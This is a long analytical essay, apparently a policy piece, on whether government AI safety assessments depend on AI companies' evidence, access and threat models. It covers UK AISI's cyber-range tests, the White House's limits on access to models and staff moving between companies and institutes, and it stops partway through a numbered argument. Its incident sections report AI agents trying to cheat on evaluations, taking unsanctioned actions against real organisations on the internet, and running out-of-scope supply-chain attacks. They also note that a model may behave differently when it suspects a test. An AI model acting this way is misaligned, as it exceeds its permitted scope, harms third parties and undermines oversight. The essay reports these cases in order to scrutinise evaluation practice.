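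The reliance on company evidence is harder to notice in the section's discussion of uplift. The section describes a recent study in which models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone with tasks that stood in for steps towards a biological weapon. The sentence about the study doesn't name the organisation that ran it, and its only citation is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Earlier studies by OpenAI and by RAND, an American research institute, had found small effects or none, generally not statistically significant. The section's strongest result on uplift therefore came from a company testing its own models.

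Anthropic's result may still be the best guide to recent models. Bengio and colleagues note that the earlier studies had few participants, who may not have been representative, and tested models that soon became outdated. A better model should give a different result. But an outsider couldn't tell from the system card alone how much of the change came from the model and how much from Anthropic's study design. Bengio and colleagues ask for larger studies to confirm the finding. The Frontier Model Forum had helped pay for another study, but its results were not available when they finished the report.

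That system card appears eight times in the section, twice as often as any other source. The share with an asterisk is 22% if each work is counted once, but about a third if every citation is counted. A chart in the same section supports the finding that the best models approach or exceed human experts on a range of test questions related to biological and chemical weapons. All four of the chart's sources are documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

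The best evidence from outside the companies concerns knowledge of virology. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about what to do when a laboratory procedure goes wrong, and put them to experts and AI models. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts. OpenAI produced neither the questions nor the comparison with experts, so the result could have contradicted the developers' claims about their models' scientific knowledge. The result doesn't show what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's advice. Three of the paper's authors also reviewed the Safety Report informally, an overlap that is hard to avoid in such a small field.

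Some sceptical evidence also has industry involvement. The Safety Report cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), among other works, for the view that practical barriers remain. The paper's 13 authors include three of the Safety Report's writers and Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere.

Outsiders have trouble gathering their own evidence because research on weapons is restricted. A realistic trial could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments keep some relevant data secret. Developers report their results in varying detail and withhold some as too sensitive to publish. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. They also warn that developers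 have incentives to withhold important information and that competition can push them to put speed before risk management. A developer may have a good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether it is instead withholding details that would embarrass the company.

### Where the finding on cyberattacks comes from

The Safety Report's list of key developments cites "security analyses by AI companies" as the source of another finding, that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI in cyber operations. Two pages later, the executive summary states much the same thing as fact. Policymakers are more likely to read the executive summary than the detailed section, and they couldn't tell from the summary that AI companies were the main source.

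For the claim about state groups, the detailed section cites four analyses, two by OpenAI and one each by Google and Anthropic. (A later passage adds a fifth, Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign.) The companies drew on their own records of how people use their models. Google, for example, reported that attackers had used AI to study known software flaws, look for ways to avoid detection and write code for hacking tools.

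The analyses count as more than one source because each company examined its own users. If OpenAI had misread its logs, the mistake would not have appeared in Google's analysis. Together they are good evidence that attackers use these models. They are much weaker evidence about how many attackers there are, or whether the attacks worked better than they would have without AI.

A company's logs also don't cover open-weight models that attackers download and run elsewhere, and companies can report only the misuse they detect. Both gaps would make the published cases an undercount. But a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that misuse is rising, because companies may be looking harder for it.

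Security firms see attacks in their customers' networks. CrowdStrike, for instance, reported that a ransomware group had used a data-destroying script that an AI model had probably written. This evidence doesn't depend on the developers' logs, so it is a useful check on the claim that attackers use AI. But a firm that finds malicious code can often only guess whether an AI wrote it, and security firms benefit when customers are worried.

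Bengio and colleagues bring much of this evidence together in a table on whether AI has contributed to recent trends in attacks. Of its 14 sources, 11 have an asterisk. The exceptions are the World Economic Forum, the office that heads the American intelligence agencies and the European Union's diplomatic service. The table cites the two public bodies only on influence operations, which are attempts to manipulate opinion. Every source on data theft and malware development is a company.

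The conclusions in the table are nonetheless cautious. The International AI Safety Report says that AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. For stolen data and malware, it says AI probably mattered less than other factors. It adds that attacks may seem more frequent because detection has improved, and that incident reports rarely allow anyone to separate the effect of AI from other causes. This is a partial check on the companies' evidence, because the logs could not be inspected, but the report could still assess whether the companies' observations supported a claim about cause and effect. It mostly concludes that they did not.

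Evidence about what AI models can do comes from a wider range of sources than evidence about how attackers use them. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a competition in which AI systems searched real software for flaws. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. The organisers knew where those flaws were, so they could score the results without relying on an AI company. The report's executive summary doesn't mention that the flaws were planted. It refers to 77% of the flaws "present in real software", but nobody could know how many there were in total.

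The chart of cyber test scores also depends less on companies than the biology chart does, since only one of its four sources has an asterisk. Testing whether a model can find a flaw in a program doesn't break a weapons treaty, so academics can run such tests and publish their methods for others to repeat. The section on cyberattacks has a higher share of sources with asterisks than the biology section, but its evidence on what models can do is easier to check.

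Some reassuring findings in the Safety Report also rest on companies' evidence. In the section on manipulation, Bengio and colleagues write that AI providers have found little sign that people widely shared content from AI-powered influence operations. They cite two OpenAI reports for this, one of which they also cite on state hackers' use of AI. They add that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The source is a post by Meta, which had as much reason to publish a low figure as a security firm has to publish a high one. The post covers only Meta's own platforms during the 2024 elections, not social media in general.

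## How independent are the tests that government institutes run themselves?

Bengio and colleagues could cite Meta's figure on AI-generated content but not check it. A government institute can do more because it runs its own tests, which may produce results that a developer dislikes. But the developer usually supplies some parts of those tests.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish control over a test's design (the tasks, scoring and interpretation of results) from control over its infrastructure (computing power, money and access to the model). In 12 evaluation projects in Africa, they found that evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. A supplier can influence evaluators without interfering with the test questions, because evaluators who will need access again have a reason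 not to embarrass whoever grants it.

### One test, part by part

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range, much harder than the one Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete in April. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and its designers planted no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

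| Part of the test | Who supplied it | OpenAI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI | High |
| State of the safeguards | Off, by arrangement with OpenAI | High |
| Background information on the model | Only OpenAI could supply what it had not published | High |
| Tasks | UK AISI, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre | Low |
| Method of drawing out the model's best performance | UK AISI, which set an objective and gave no hints | Low |
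| Scoring | UK AISI, which checked for one correct answer | Low |
| Human baseline | Press accounts mention none; UK AISI compared the models with GPT-5.6 Sol | Some, as the maker of all three models |
| Decision to publish | UK AISI | Indirect, since OpenAI could refuse access next time |

UK AISI came close to an independent check on the tasks and the scoring. It spent five months designing the range with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. To succeed, a model had to produce the correct hash, or coded form, of an administrator's password. That answer is either right or wrong, so scoring it required no interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also shows that not every model passes.

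The same Romanian report notes that the models' behaviour supports OpenAI's judgement that both have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. The government body's agreement adds evidence because it followed a test that could have contradicted that judgement.

UK AISI depended completely on OpenAI for access. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI says that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that it launched the model with stricter safeguards. Customers therefore use a different version from the one the institute tested, and they have to take OpenAI's word for how closely the two match apart from the safeguards.

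UK AISI also misconfigured its test, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result therefore shows what the models can do from inside a network, but not whether they could have got in. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting positions separately. An institute that designs its own tests can still make errors, but OpenAI's tests are unlikely to contain this one.

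An agent's measured capability also depends on how much computing power the institute lets it use, as UK AISI showed earlier in 2026. A model that fails under a low limit may only have run out of computing power. The cost was modest for GPT-6.2 Astra, for which Mathur reports a median of $168 per successful run.

UK AISI carried out some of its work on computing budgets with Irregular, a security company that is also OpenAI's outside safety partner, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular describes its own tests of the model and thanks OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it was able to conduct. A firm that advises both sides can bring the same assumptions to the developer's tests and the government's. UK AISI's named partner for Zero Energy, the National Cyber Security Centre, does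 not sell models.

### Findings that developers had little reason to advertise

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

A week later the institute discovered a more serious incident on its own systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August, says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation on 28 July. Staff contained the incident within about an hour and then reviewed every run. The evaluation had tested seven models on two cyber ranges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.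 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

The actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained episode, and some agents used what an earlier agent had left online.

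UK AISI's own choices contributed to the attacks on real targets. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and actions. It had not told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers.

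UK AISI accepts that its test design partly enabled the behaviour, but replies that faulty instructions cannot fully explain it, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Willison's objection is a good reason not to assume that ordinary users would see such behaviour. But the finding is directly relevant to developers that let a model work unsupervised on their own systems, because they may create conditions much like those in the test.

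Developers disclose such incidents too. In late July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own evaluations. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were behind it. On the day UK AISI published its account, OpenAI also disclosed a case that Irregular had uncovered. UK AISI's account differs from the developers' disclosures because it came from a body that was not defending a product.

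The institute admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. These admissions make the rest of its account more credible, because the institute had its own reputation to defend. It said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review. But it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find out why the agents acted as they did, so even its own investigation relied partly on the developers.

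AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the September test, which took place entirely in simulation. The UK institute ran the model through cyber evaluations modelled on the recent incidents, before its public release and with its cyber classifiers off. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one, outside the permitted scope, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

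An ambiguity in the set-up may explain part of the difference. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The older models never asked. But even after the institute rewrote the instructions to specify exactly what was in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on an out-of-scope simulated target.

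OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. Its safety overview states that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the government's simulation, however, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks between four and five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

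Both results can be right, because they concern different work under different conditions. A company choosing a model for office tasks should probably give more weight to OpenAI's figures, and one planning to use an agent for security work should give more to UK AISI's. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have thought the new model better behaved in general. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

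Like any past disagreement, this one makes UK AISI's later agreement with OpenAI about the Critical level more informative.

Even so, part of the September test came from a developer. UK AISI simulated the scenarios with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, according to Clauday's blog post *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. If developers and governments all used the same simulator, it would become a common source of error. Outsiders can inspect Petri's code, though, and using a rival's tool is not a sign of bias against OpenAI.

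### What the institutes say their tests do not show

The institutes describe their results more cautiously than many people who quote them. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the paper behind the December announcement, UK AISI warns that the results "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged". The test measured what the models could do without safeguards and was not meant to show whether the product on sale is safe.

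Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre on two limits of the results. They are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", and they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The simulated network had automated defences but nobody monitoring it, which makes the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. But Haigh also noted that the network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test may understate the danger to a badly run company.

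After the July incident, UK AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in different contexts". It was also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. In September it named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave better if it suspects a test, or worse if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The 29.2% figure therefore cannot serve as an estimate of what would happen outside the simulation. The institute said only that it was "possible" that the model would attempt the same behaviour there.

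The September test looked for a kind of failure that earlier incidents had already revealed. If a later model passes it, UK AISI will have shown only that this known problem has become rarer under the test's conditions. The institute acknowledged that a full assessment "also requires spotting novel failures", which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

### Models that anyone can download

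An institute that tests an open-weight model picks the version, removes the safeguards itself, and can repeat the test years later even if the developer objects. In July 2026, UK AISI published a study of two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks they performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

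Having a model's weights also lets outsiders run tests they otherwise could not. In October the institute examined a safeguard for open-weight protein models, in which developers leave certain data out of training. The safeguard was effective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training after release. Testing a model's resistance to fine-tuning requires the ability to train it further, which only the developer can grant for a closed model.

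Even the study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro needed some access to closed models, because it measured how far the two open models were behind them. A government can use a released closed model as an ordinary customer, but safeguards may then block cyber tasks, making the closed model look weaker than it is and the open models look closer to it than they are. For a fair comparison, the companies that own the closed models must cooperate by providing them with safeguards off.

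Tests that don't need the developer's permission also come late. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a government that could test only open-weight models would learn of a new cyber ability about half a year after a closed model had it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that UK AISI expects that open-weight models may match the abilities seen in the Zero Energy test in 2027. Anyone, including attackers, could then study those abilities without asking permission.

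The US institute has also evaluated Chinese open-weight models. It assessed GLM-5.2 and worked with UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which found that the model trailed the leading American closed models. UK AISI published the result in July, a month after the reported order that stopped the US institute from publishing on leading models.

Easier access therefore skews the public record, especially in the United States. Chinese models with released weights can be tested without their developers' consent, while closed American models are tested only when their developers agree. The centre's silence on American models widens the difference. A finding that a Chinese rival trails also suits the administration, which wants the United States to lead in AI. The finding is still more credible than that suggests, because a second government took part and anyone with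 enough computing power can download Kimi K3 and try to repeat its half of the comparison.

The British record is also skewed towards two developers. UK AISI regularly tests closed models, but those singled out by name in its list of posts almost always come from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the titles or summaries up to late October 2026 names a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although the institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Some broader studies cover models that the summaries don't name, so the institute has probably tested models from more developers than the list suggests. Still, a reader could easily conclude that the dangers are confined to those two companies' models.

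This gives developers an incentive to refuse such tests. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off, and the resulting figure of 29.2% appeared in headlines. If a developer had refused, there would have been no figure to report. Anyone who compares developers by their published government results should not count a missing result as a good one.

### When UK AISI lost access

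On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

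Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's account as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, also says a British official confirmed the report, so the main facts don't rest on Politico's sources alone.

By then Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, stating that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". In the same announcement, the company said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company is on record as wanting to avoid the British tests.

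The request also covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing. The White House asked only for a delay, but a delay is enough to prevent a test before release. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can use it like any other customer, though it would still need the developer's help to switch off the safeguards.

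The British government did not dispute the report. It replied that UK AISI "continues to work closely with the US government", with other countries and with leading companies, including these two. Earlier that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Anthropic's latest model. He wrote that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and that its relationships still allowed it to test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry.

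The events of the autumn support him in OpenAI's case. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model went on sale in November, so either the White House relaxed its request or American officials had finished their own review. Anthropic's case is less clear, because UK AISI's list of posts up to late October includes none about Mythos 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. In December the institute said only that it expected to test other developers' models on Zero Energy in the future.

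The episode shows that the British tests depend on access that has little protection. Developers grant it voluntarily, and according to enikos.gr, the request forced them to choose between withholding their models from the UK institute and risking the White House's displeasure. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars itself, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Britain has no comparable power over a model stored on American computers.

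The request also affected what the public could learn, because UK AISI publishes many of its findings on American models, while the US centre had stopped doing so. Putting the American review first meant that, at least for a while, officials might know what a new model could do while outsiders had only the developer's account.

### Who directs the US institute

White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the June order to stop publishing, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They said the halt was to last while officials implemented President Trump's new executive order on AI. White House officials also told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to evaluate models internally.

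Cairncross's office made the September request about UK AISI. The Information reported in October, according to Reuters, that three senior officials of the centre would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November the Associated Press reported that staff had already been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these accounts rely mainly on unnamed officials, but different newsrooms obtained them over five months and they are consistent with one another.

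Political direction and dependence on companies are separate problems. The US centre could design its own tasks, run them on its own computers and reach a conclusion without any developer's influence, but an official could still block its publication. UK AISI can publish results that embarrass a developer, but it cannot test a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access.

The direction in which political pressure would push the findings is also hard to predict. Critics fear leniency towards the technology industry, but the administration has quarrelled with part of it. The director who lost his post in April was a former Anthropic researcher, and some officials thought the White House removed him because of its feud with the company. Officials with a grudge against one developer might welcome harsh findings about it. Readers can discount a developer's praise of its own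 safeguards because they know which way it is biased, but they cannot correct for political bias when they don't know its direction.

At least one company, OpenAI, has opposed weakening the centre. It discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving the centre's power, and has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. This support is weak evidence of how strict the centre's tests are, because OpenAI may value competent testing or may prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could delay its launches. Analysts thought that developers might change their release plans if they feared such delays.

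UK AISI is part of a government department, so political interests can influence it too. TRT Haber reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already received the Zero Energy findings when he spoke publicly about keeping AI under human control, the day before the institute published them. In September he had argued at the United Nations for the institute to play a leading role in AI safety and regulation. A government that promotes its institute abroad gains from results that make the institute look indispensable. Outsiders can at least examine how the institute reached the Zero Energy results, because it published a paper on the test and disclosed the error that had given the models a head start.

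## How do company experts and company threat models shape official assessments?

UK AISI wrote the Zero Energy tasks itself, but someone first had to decide that a model breaking into a company's network was a danger worth five months of work. Such decisions depend on a threat model, which can pass from a developer to a government without being cited. An official may hear it in a private briefing, or a new employee may bring it from a previous job at a developer.

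### Briefings and joint working groups

In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported on 17 April, in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles planned to sound out the company's head, Dario Amodei, about the model. Wiles did not usually deal with day-to-day AI policy, but according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), she was receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concerns about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped to reopen contact with the company.

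Officials could hardly have assessed Mythos without talking to the company that built it. But private meetings leave no public minutes, so when an official repeats a company's concern, outsiders can't tell whether the official examined test data or heard a summary from the chief executive.

Officials who have contact with a company can still act against it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that in June the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks, citing national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then lifted the ban, saying the company had addressed the government's concerns. The article does not mention any government test of the changes, so its readers cannot tell whether officials confirmed the fixes or accepted Anthropic's account of them.

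In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to work out how the government could examine new models before release. The group would give companies a more formal role. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. The plan was still under discussion when she wrote, and the executive order that followed in June left testing voluntary.

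The White House has continued to invite companies to take the lead. In September an official told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that companies have the most expertise in AI and that the leading ones "need to come to a consensus on what they want". An official who holds this view relies on developers to shape policy as well as to supply facts.

President Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser, joined the council earlier in 2026. He may bring a different bias from a developer's, since investors often have stakes in the companies that regulation would affect.

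### Hiring in both directions

Collin Burns, who was director of the US centre for only days in April 2026, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

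His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the NIST head who has been acting director since July, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. Neither man had made his career at an AI developer, so company assumptions were less likely to reach the centre through its director. But the centre also lost a director with inside knowledge of how two of the companies worked.

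Staff move between government institutes and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Two of UK AISI's most senior technical staff in 2025, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and chief technology officer Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind.

The outside evaluators that governments turn to have similar ties. METR examined the Hugging Face breach, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI safety at the US institute. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, which METR told Curi was after the investigation had ended. METR also recently hired an Anthropic employee. It says it takes no funding from leading AI developers, although Hatheway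 notes that developers give it computing credits.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' staff are well suited to judging what models can do. They have a point, because someone who has run a developer's tests may know that the staff had too little time, or that a different prompt would have produced a much worse result. An outsider reading the system card would have no reason to suspect either. But the same person may share the developer's assumptions about which attackers matter and what kind of test is convincing, and is unlikely to notice a mistake that all their former colleagues also made.

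The public record doesn't show which of these effects is larger. Press reports and official biographies name the people in senior posts, but they rarely reveal who chose a particular test or whether anyone stayed out of a decision about a former employer. All the people named here changed employers, whereas in a secondment a company lends an employee to the government and usually keeps paying the salary. That would be a closer tie, because the employee expects to go back.

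### What policy experts say about company influence

The most detailed account of these channels is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one serving and one former congressional staffer, five people from universities and research organisations, six from American civil society groups, three from European ones and one from a British think tank. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

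In 17 interviews about which methods of industry influence mattered most in American AI policy, 15 included mentions of agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details of a model, in 9. In 7, interviewees mentioned officials' deference to people with technical or social standing.

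A British policy expert described companies holding workshops that frame which AI harms are most important. Another interviewee thought that company safety policies, such as Anthropic's, "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone who might disagree.

Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By that definition, an official who learns something true from a company and acts on it has not been captured. They also call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

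The study is good evidence of how company influence works, but it doesn't measure the extent of that influence. The sample was small, partly chosen for convenience, and included no current developer employees who could dispute the accounts. The interviews also predate most of the official assessments discussed here.

Later research is mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments to ten US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, adjusting for comment length, which suggests that companies were not flooding officials with their own evidence. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

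Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture policy through information. But public comments don't include private briefings, and a company that can brief the White House chief of staff has less need to write to an agency. The study also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions, and it measured what evidence people sent to officials, not what the officials relied on.

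*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much harsher, describing company influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. The methods of influence it found include former policymakers going on to advise or work for major AI companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Such cases show that these methods exist, but they can't show how often officials resisted them.

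Birhane and colleagues found that companies' dominant argument was that regulation stifles innovation. Wei's interviewees likewise worried mostly about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. If companies are shaping official views, much of their effort goes into making AI seem to need less oversight. The suspicion that official warnings are really company warnings does not by itself explain this lobbying. Part of the explanation may be that a developer can emphasise catastrophic dangers, present its own safeguards as the remedy and still oppose binding rules.

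### Six lists of dangers

The table compares three developers' safety frameworks with three official documents, all as of the end of 2025. The official documents include the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models.

| Document | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Loss of control or automated AI research | Manipulation of people |
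|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | AI that improves itself | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Under study, with no formal threshold | Automated AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Loss of control | Yes |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Attacks by AI without meaningful human oversight | AI that evades its developer's or user's control | No |
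| UK AISI research agenda, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Autonomous systems | Yes |

All six cover biological and chemical weapons, and all give some attention to hacking and to AI that people might struggle to control. This similarity would appear whether officials had copied the developers, the developers had copied officials, or both had listened to the same scientists, so the dates matter more than the wording for working out who influenced whom.

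Developers wrote about most of these dangers early. OpenAI discussed weapons, hacking, influence operations and models that might seek power in its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had voluntarily committed to test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and for models that could copy themselves. The government and the companies produced that list together, so it isn't independent support for either side's view. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September.

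Other dates are harder to reconcile with the charge that company threat models shaped official ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined the models of greatest concern by three dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. OpenAI's first safety framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. The list of dangers in California's SB 53 is close to the executive order's, so the state could have taken it from there without consulting any company framework.

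European officials did not follow OpenAI on manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a danger, but its April 2025 version dropped it. The EU Code included manipulation in its first draft in November 2024 and kept it in the final text of July 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months later, but the timing doesn't prove that it copied the Code, because its researchers had already published tests of persuasion in March 2024.

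According to the drafting records, companies took part in drafting the EU Code but did not control the result. Independent experts chaired the drafting groups, which had around 1,000 participants, and model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The Code's list of risks also follows the AI Act, whose preamble names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attributes this concern to unspecified "international approaches". The text of the law therefore does not identify where European legislators found the categories.

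California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, and his office later described SB 53 as building on its recommendations. The report lists writers from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None of the draft's named reviewers is listed under a developer's name, unlike the industry reviewers of the International AI Safety Report.

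Listed affiliations do not always show a person's ties to AI companies. Miles Brundage, a reviewer whom the report lists without an employer, had recently left OpenAI after several years in policy research. Another reviewer, Helen Toner, had sat on OpenAI's board. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three scholars who led the project, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. A count of company employees in the list would leave out all three, although their advice may have been excellent and independent.

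Yoshua Bengio, an academic on the same list, reviewed the Californian draft, chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Safety Report for a definition of artificial general intelligence. Agreement between these three documents therefore counts for less than agreement between three separate groups of experts, although the person they have in common is from outside the companies.

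### Are governments laundering companies' assumptions?

Money laundering makes the proceeds of a crime look like the income of an honest business. Critics of official risk assessments can make a similar charge about assumptions, which runs as follows:

1. Developers chose the threat models.
2. Officials adopted them.
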